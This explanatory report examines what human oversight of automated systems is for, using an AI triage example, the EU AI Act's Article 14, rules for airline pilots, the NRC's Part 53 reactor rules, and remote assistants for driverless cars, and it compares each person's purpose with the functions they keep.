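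*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks. Written cases, for example, don't include a crowded waiting room or a patient who is getting worse. Studies that use them are good evidence that capable, trained people often accept wrong advice, but much weaker evidence of how many mistakes a triage nurse would catch.

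### Why explanations may not be enough

Having the AI explain itself may not solve the hospital's problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. When they were shown the usual long list of steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed. A nurse whose purpose is to correct the AI is worse off with more confidence if accuracy doesn't also improve.

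*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining an AI's proposals can't by itself give a person an active role, because the person still only accepts or rejects them. The paper proposes replacing one large AI with many "primitives", small automatic tools whose purpose and steps a person can follow. The person sets priorities and decides which tools to use. In the paper's railway example, "select the best rerouting strategy" is too large a task for a primitive because it involves several trade-offs. Identifying the trains that a disruption will affect between two stated times is about the right size.

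For triage, one tool could list patients whose blood pressure has fallen since they arrived, and another could list those who have waited too long for their symptoms. The nurse would then decide who goes first. This would keep the nurse thinking about the patients, but it might be less accurate than a larger model that weighs everything at once. Dettling and colleagues haven't yet tested their method, so their claim about explanations is still only a plausible argument.

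### Answering for the decision

A nurse who answers for triage decisions needs real authority over them and enough knowledge to use that authority. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reports that leaders at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts worked with the nurses' union when they introduced a triage tool called KATE AI. They promised that nurses would have the final say over care and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. The second promise matters because a nurse who risks a reprimand for each override has formal authority but cannot freely use it.

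People can also gradually lose authority without any change in the rules. In the tool's first weeks at UMass, a nurse disagreed with it about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. A member of staff said the nurses were "definitely sold" after that. One dramatic case is a poor guide to how often the tool is right, though it may deserve their trust. To answer for their decisions, the nurses would need to know how often overrides had helped or harmed patients.

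Suppose the nurse in the invented hospital has 40 seconds per patient and must write a report to explain each disagreement with the AI. The nurse will click to approve nearly every recommendation. If a patient then dies in the waiting room, the nurse will be on record as having approved the decision.

The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. Crootof and colleagues add that the operator shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the accident.

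One example is the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong station had it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

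The captain had some control because he chose the manual mode, but he lacked the information to make that a real choice. A hospital can avoid putting its nurses in the same position by matching each person's responsibility to what that person decides. Nurses can answer for what they saw and did at the bedside. A manager who chose the AI, set its threshold for "urgent" and allowed 40 seconds per patient should answer for those decisions. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Such a record could have helped the Chinese nurses whose triage takes three to five minutes, who had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when an AI was involved.

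### Justifying the decision and slowing it down

To justify a decision, the nurse must be able to tell patients the true reason they have to wait. This requires knowing which facts the recommendation depended on and having time to talk. If the screen shows only "can wait", the nurse will have to guess the reason.

The hospital can test the explanations nurses give for the AI's recommendations. Suppose a nurse tells a patient, "You can wait because your oxygen level is normal." The hospital can enter the same case with a low oxygen level and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, oxygen was probably not the reason. This test doesn't apply when the nurse makes the decision independently, because then the nurse's own reasons are what matter.

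If the nurse is there to add friction, the nurse needs only the power to delay. The hospital might require a ten-minute pause before the AI can send anyone home, in case the patient gets worse or a relative arrives with more information. The person who delays the case needs no medical training. The pause should not apply to patients rated urgent, because delay is dangerous for them.

### Why one button can't do all this

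The "approve" button makes the nurse's click necessary for every decision, but the four purposes call for different functions:

| Purpose | What the nurse has to do | What a click leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Examine the patient first, then change wrong recommendations | Whether the nurse looked at the patient |
| Accountability | Make the decision, with the authority and knowledge to refuse | Whether refusing was a real option |
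| Justification | Find out the true reasons and explain them | Whether anyone could give a reason |
| Friction | Hold the case for a set time | Whether the delay was long enough to matter |

Adding more buttons wouldn't remove the conflicts. If 30 patients arrive each hour, one nurse has two minutes for each. A nurse who sees only the ten most doubtful cases has six minutes for each, which is much better for correcting errors, but then nobody at the bedside answers for the other 20 decisions or explains them to the patients. The hospital could make the physician in charge answerable for the rule that sends only doubtful cases to the nurse, and train a receptionist to explain the waiting times.

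Baum and Laux describe a similar conflict between taking part in a decision and overseeing it. In their terms, a nurse who must click before the process can continue is a gate. An overseer is a switch who has also prepared systematically for the task and can monitor the process and step in to reduce the risks substantially. A nurse who does both jobs and keeps the queue moving all day may find it hard to question whether the queue is in the right order.

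### Can oversight rules make things worse?

According to Crootof and colleagues, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, objected more broadly in 2022 that requirements for human oversight often legitimise faulty and controversial government algorithms without fixing their flaws. More than forty US government policies require some kind of human oversight or involvement.

Suppose a health ministry learns that a triage AI rates too many emergencies as low priority, and responds by requiring a nurse to approve each recommendation. The ministry can now say that a nurse checks every decision, which makes it harder for critics to get the AI withdrawn, although it still makes the same mistakes and the nurse may catch few of them. Without the rule, the ministry might have had to fix the AI or stop using it. Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions.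 Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

One reply to Green is that organisations can design better oversight. Baum and Laux offer two remedies for cases where the same person takes part in a decision and oversees it, though they don't expect either to remove the conflict. One is to divide oversight into layers. The nurse would watch individual decisions. A separate team would look for patterns across thousands of them, and could notice that the AI often underrates older patients, which a nurse seeing one patient at a time might never discover. A third group would check that the hospital followed the law. The other remedy is to show people when their judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is similar, and it improved physicians' scores.

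Remedies like these might improve other kinds of oversight, but they don't resolve Green's complaint about a rule that assumes oversight will work. The trial with the traffic light and the study of court reviewers both measured what people achieved with a particular tool, which is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce first. The ministry could run the AI on past cases with and without nurses, and approve it only if the nurses caught enough of the emergencies the AI missed. Oversight that passed this test would give the AI some deserved legitimacy.

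### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which means a person has a duty to watch the system and to correct, override or stop it. Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. The European Commission is slightly more cautious in its draft guidelines, saying that such systems "may qualify", according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

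Under the EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. That purpose covers correcting the system and providing resilience if it fails. The article doesn't require the overseer to take the blame, slow decisions down or explain them to patients.

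Companies that supply high-risk systems must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second column applies them to the triage example:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know which kinds of patients it tends to underrate |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Keep checking after months of good recommendations |
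| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "can wait" means an hour or a day |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Move a patient up without asking permission |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Switch it off and return to ordinary triage |

This is a far better specification than "a human must approve". Baum and Laux think Article 14 may protect people better than the EU data protection rule that a click could satisfy, because it requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. For one use, remote biometric identification, the law also requires people to take part in the decision. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

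The five abilities don't include having enough time, and a nurse can't use them without it. Awareness of over-reliance may also do little good. In the 2025 trial, physicians who received flawed advice scored worse than those who received sound advice, despite 20 hours of training. The article also sets no level of risk reduction that counts as effective. Baum and Laux acknowledge the same difficulty in their own definition, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". A hospital could set its own standard, for example that nurses must catch at least half of the emergencies in which the AI tells the patient to wait.

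Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is a product covered by existing EU safety law, or part of one, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. It also softens the general duty to train staff, requiring organisations to support their employees' AI literacy rather than ensure it.

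When a supplier puts a triage AI into service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private hospital that installs a triage AI now and never significantly changes it may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

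## How do aviation, nuclear power and driverless cars define the human's purpose?

The EU AI Act states what human oversight must achieve before it lists what the overseer has to be able to do. Older safety rules usually set the number of people, their licences and the chain of command, and readers have to infer the purpose from the duties. This is fairly easy for an airline captain but harder for the co-pilot, and airlines can't tell what would replace the co-pilot until they know the co-pilot's purpose.

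### The captain's authority

Under US federal aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must explain why in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. Under international rules, the pilot in command is responsible even while someone else handles the controls.

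So the captain has two purposes. One is accountability, and the other is close to Schutte's exception handler, since the captain wouldn't need permission to break the rules if they covered every situation. The captain also has the authority that both purposes need, but authority isn't enough. The 737 MAX crews had it but lacked the information to use it well.

The rules do less to ensure that captains stay ready. In a US nuclear study also called *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) quote a 2013 safety alert in which the FAA warned that pilots who use automatic flight systems continuously could become less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. The FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when workload is low. Airlines must train pilots in some manual skills, such as recovering from a stall, but they largely decide how much pilots fly by hand on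 ordinary flights. The alert also focuses on handling the aircraft, while the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis.

### What is the second pilot for?

US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, one of them designated second in command. The rules for certifying large aircraft base the minimum crew on workload, and one factor they list is that a pilot may become incapacitated. These rules and what crews do suggest that the second pilot's purpose is to share the work, catch the other pilot's mistakes, and take over if the other pilot becomes incapacitated.

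Aviation medicine has quantified the last of these. Under the "1 per cent rule", developed for two-pilot crews, a pilot may fly with up to a 1 per cent chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of flying time, around takeoff and landing, is critical, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one of every 100 incapacitations at those times. Multiplying the hourly risk by these two fractions gives one fatal accident in a billion hours.

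With only one pilot aboard and no automatic landing, incapacitation at any point in the flight could be fatal. The risk would rise a thousandfold, to one in a million per hour. An automatic landing system would have to succeed 999 times in 1,000 to bring the risk back down, and it would still serve only one of the second pilot's three purposes.

### One pilot in cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, as EASA defines them, one pilot may fly alone during cruise if the flight is as safe as with two pilots at the controls. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from takeoff to landing with nobody else in the cockpit.

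The first proposal matters most on long flights, where airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can rest in turn. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone, the other could sleep, and the airline would need fewer pilots. EASA's stated reasons for the research include technical progress, the needs of the industry, and possible gains in safety and efficiency. Manufacturers can reasonably argue that cruise is usually quiet, that the autopilot already does the flying, and that a well-rested pilot will be in better condition to land.

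A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the research. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reported experiments on one-pilot cruise in normal flight and during failures. EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, also part of the project, covered boredom, fatigue and grogginess after waking. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) then assessed the risks of both proposals.

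The project concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the unsolved risks. Its headline overstates the decision, because EASA paused its work for insufficient evidence and did not find that one pilot can never be safe enough.

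The three purposes help to explain the result:

| Purpose of the second pilot | While that pilot sleeps | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Share the work during a failure | Unavailable until awake and up to date | Automation that takes over tasks from the pilot flying |
| Catch mistakes | Unavailable | An independent automatic monitor |
| Take over from a colleague who collapses | Available after a delay | A health monitor that wakes the sleeper, or an automatic landing |

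One-pilot cruise weakens the third purpose least, because both pilots are at the controls for takeoff and landing. But something has to detect that the pilot flying has collapsed or fallen asleep. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits to have systems for managing workload, tracking the pilot's health and detecting security threats, and various autonomous backups, before it reconsiders single-pilot operations. These would cover sharing the work and taking over from a colleague. Nothing on the list obviously replaces a colleague who notices that the pilot flying has selected the wrong altitude, unless one of the backups does.

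The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the finding "could not be clearer" and that the idea has stalled for now, FLYER reports. Unions also have jobs to protect, which gives reason to check their safety argument but not to dismiss it. EASA's own researchers reached much the same conclusion, and NASA's crew-size study had already found that lone pilots took longer to start the right checklist. Airbus is likely to continue its research, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). To change EASA's mind, it will have to show how its cockpit serves each of the three purposes, because a low average workload in cruise answers only part of the concern.

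### Who does what in a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long asked reactor designers to explain how they divide work between people and automation. Its staff use guidance called *NUREG-0711, Rev. 3* to review a design's human factors programme. In one of the programme's twelve elements, the designer identifies the functions the plant needs and allocates them. Task analysis, staffing and training come later in the guidance.

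At conventional plants, this analysis has had limited influence on crew size because a separate rule sets the minimum. For example, a site with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on each shift, regardless of how the designer allocates the work.

In a study for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins reviewed research, consulted experts and visited a company developing adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as conditions change. They found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also seemed to help operators notice failures and recover from them, though there was less research on this. Designers had little guidance on which functions should move between person and machine.

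The study gives several reasons why plants still need people. Some functions are too difficult or expensive to automate, or would need sensors that don't exist. Leftover allocation and allocation by cost are based on these reasons. Other reasons describe a purpose for the operator. People should exercise judgement when the consequences are very serious, handle events that designers didn't anticipate, and be the last line of defence when automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins criticise designers who automate whatever is feasible and cost-effective, since the leftover functions may not suit the operator's responsibilities.

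Designers also have a strong financial reason to reduce the number of operators. O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2012 estimate that labour accounts for well over half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs. Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional ones, so they can't easily cover the cost of a crew of the same size.

### A reactor that doesn't rely on its operators

On 30 March 2026, the NRC published a licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, which took effect at the end of April. The rule does not set a fixed crew size. Its section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to show how they allocate safety functions to people, automation and the physical features of the plant. Applicants must also describe the roles of staff and automation in normal operation and emergencies, and submit a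 staffing plan for approval.

In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) said it moved function allocation from guidance into the regulations because reviewers of new designs need this information to understand the operator's role and judge the staffing plan. One commenter wanted to delete the requirement, partly because the older rules had no equivalent. The NRC replied that the older rules lacked one because they prescribed the crew.

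Part 53 divides plants into two classes. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility, safety may depend on what operators do to limit an accident. A "self-reliant-mitigation" facility has to manage without them. Its designer might use fuel in which the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, and let the remaining heat escape without pumps. The section *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five tests for this class, in which a "credited" action is one that the safety analysis counts on:

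1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on people to mitigate an accident.
2. Risk assessments show that this is true for the accidents analysed.
3. The function allocation shows that no safety function relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant's response uses only features that credible human mistakes can't disable, and that don't need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. The plant's layers of protection are adequate without any important human action.

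A highly automated plant could easily fail the tests. In its response, the NRC stresses that they concern whether safe operation relies on the operator, not how autonomous the plant is. One commenter asked the agency to add digital software and controls to the examples of acceptable protection in the fourth test. The agency refused because it wanted very robust protection, such as the inherent features of a design. The distinction is sensible because software can contain mistakes that its programmers didn't notice, as the Qantas dives showed.

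The draft of the fifth test could have been read as requiring every layer of protection to work without people. The NRC relaxed it to avoid discouraging designers from letting operators provide extra protection. Operators may still make the plant safer, as long as it would be safe enough if they did nothing.

### The operator who remains

Self-reliant plants still have "generally licensed reactor operators". The NRC licenses each operator individually at other plants, but at these plants the rule itself grants a licence to anyone who is employed in the post and meets the conditions. Operators must still pass the company's NRC-approved training and examination programme. A commenter called the simulator requirements too burdensome for operators with no safety functions. The NRC kept a separate programme with periodic examinations because it wanted uniform standards and proof that operators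 still had the necessary knowledge.

According to *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, these operators must be able to understand plant data, evaluate emergencies, shut down the reactor, send staff where needed and notify the authorities. They also have administrative duties, such as controlling maintenance and complying with limits on radioactive releases. The company must have enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and ensure that someone is always responsible. This doesn't necessarily require a crew in a control room, since the NRC says self-reliant plants may or may not be continuously staffed. Its rules also don't prevent one company from licensing an operator for reactors at different locations.

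The rule clearly removes one purpose, because nobody has to prevent an analysed accident from becoming a disaster. People remain accountable and keep a limited role as exception handlers. Under the section *Facility licensee requirements*, a company may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety requires it and no permitted action is obviously adequate. At a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. The staffing plan must also explain how operators can get help from someone with engineering expertise in "a situation not covered by procedures or training".

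These provisions are consistent with the five tests. The tests apply only to events that somebody has analysed, so a plant that passes them all may still need a person to handle an event that nobody foresaw. The operator's functions only partly fit this purpose. The authority to depart from the licence and the ability to shut down the reactor both help, but an operator who has never had to intervene may struggle to judge whether a departure is wise. Some designers also want operators to do other jobs around the site, and the NRC points out that an operator working elsewhere might not hear the control-room alarms.

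This shouldn't matter in an ordinary accident, because the design doesn't depend on the operator's response. But in an unforeseen accident, the plant depends on how quickly the operator can understand the situation and reach an engineer. Part 53 is too new to have an operating record that shows how well this works. The NRC is already considering more changes, and in May 2026 it proposed separate *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*.

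### Two kinds of driver

Car makers can't yet guarantee a safe outcome on every road without a human, so many of them rely on a driver in one of two ways, which correspond to Levels 2 and 3 of the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must respond when the car alerts them. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set areas or conditions and must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

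| Person | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The road, if they keep looking at it | Steer or brake at any moment |
| Driver on call (Level 3) | Perhaps only a film or a phone until the car asks for help | Take over, after looking up and working out what is happening |
| Remote assistant (Level 4) | What the car's cameras and sensors send, and the car's question | Answer or suggest a path, but usually not steer or brake |

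The supervising driver's purpose is to correct the car immediately, and the driver is usually responsible if it crashes. The controls suit this purpose because the driver can override the car directly, but the work doesn't. The driver spends nearly all the time watching a system that seldom fails, which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people did poorly when other tasks competed for their attention. A product's name can make this worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires constant human supervision.

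A driver on call has a more realistic job, if the car gives enough warning. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the car normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops. The driver's purpose is therefore mainly to continue a journey that the car can't continue alone, and the car has to protect the people inside if the driver doesn't take over. Ten seconds is enough time to grab the wheel but may not be enough to understand a complicated junction. A car that stops in a motorway lane also creates a new danger.

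The passenger in a driverless car has no driving functions. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) describes a June 2026 US proposal to let companies leave out the brake pedal in vehicles built only for automated driving. Such a car couldn't rely on the passenger to take over, so any human help would have to come from outside the car.

### The remote assistant

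Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The US staff include an emergency team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

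That is one assistant for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 people could answer 140 requests a minute, or one from each car about every 21 minutes. This might be ample on a normal day, but outsiders can't check without knowing how often the cars request help. In early 2026, US Senator Markey asked seven companies for that figure, and all of them refused to give it.

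Markey's inquiry also examined the delay between car and assistant. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US assistants and 250 for those overseas. Markey's office treats the longer delay as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most assistants don't drive the cars, and an extra tenth of a second matters little when they are telling a stationary car whether a road is closed. Delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave the inquiry no figures for its delay.

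The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case that tested what an assistant contributes. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

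The car had stopped correctly, but the assistant responsible for resolving uncertain cases gave it permission to proceed illegally. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, whether the connection was slow, and why the car followed bad advice. The lack of a US licence seems unlikely to explain much, because the assistants without one work overseas. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds also wouldn't hide stop arms that were still out when the car moved off. The investigators haven't yet said what the assistant could see, or for how long.

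The third question is the most important for the assistant's purpose. All seven companies told the inquiry that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said that its system can reject an assistant's suggestions. That safeguard didn't work here. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene may also be unable to tell when the answer is wrong. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm a "No" about a school bus, since waiting a few more seconds would do little harm. Doing this for every question would make queues like those in the San Francisco blackout more likely.

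Assistants who wait for the car to request help also can't correct a mistake that the software doesn't detect. Austin's school district has reported at least 19 incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, and the incidents continued after Waymo updated its software in December 2025. A triage nurse who sees only the cases an AI selects has the same limitation.

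Remote staff are better suited to some other work. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But remote staff can't physically move a stalled car. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet, because the car had no driver to move it.

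### Should someone sit in the driverless car?

Minneapolis has considered requiring a human behind the wheel of Waymo's driverless cars. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, reports that safety is a major reason for the proposal, but protecting drivers' jobs is a bigger one. A person there for safety would have to supervise the car constantly and might still add little because Waymo's cars seldom crash, while a person there to protect a job would only have to be present. A compromise would be to pay local staff to reach stalled cars quickly, which would employ fewer people but give them useful work.

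California took a different approach in regulations its DMV announced in April 2026, which set standards for remote drivers and assistants, including their qualifications and training, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must report more about system failures and cars that get stuck, and the state can limit the size of a fleet for safety reasons. Data on stuck cars would help the state check whether assistants are serving part of their purpose, though the rules don't state that purpose in full.

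Federal officials are also working on rules for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The cars still need help as the fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

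The purposes in this table are inferred from the rules and from what people do, because few of the rules state a purpose outright:

| Person | Purpose | Functions retained | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline captain | Answer for the flight and handle emergencies that the rules don't cover | Command, including authority to break the rules | Ordinary flights may give too little practice |
| Second pilot | Share the work, catch mistakes and replace a colleague who collapses | Cross-checking, monitoring and flying | Small with two pilots awake; a sleeping pilot can't cross-check |
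| Operator of an interaction-dependent reactor | Take the actions that safety relies on | Those actions, monitoring and shutdown | Depends on the allocation and staffing plan |
| Operator of a self-reliant reactor | Answer for the plant and respond to events nobody analysed | Monitoring, shutdown, directing staff and approving emergency departures | None for analysed accidents; little practice for others |
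| Supervising driver | Correct the car immediately | Watching, with full control available | Long periods of watching make a quick correction less likely |
| Driver on call | Continue the journey when the car can't | Taking over on request | May have too little time to understand the situation |
| Remote assistant | Resolve situations the car can't interpret | Answering questions, suggesting a path and calling for help | Depends on the car to ask, and can't physically move it |
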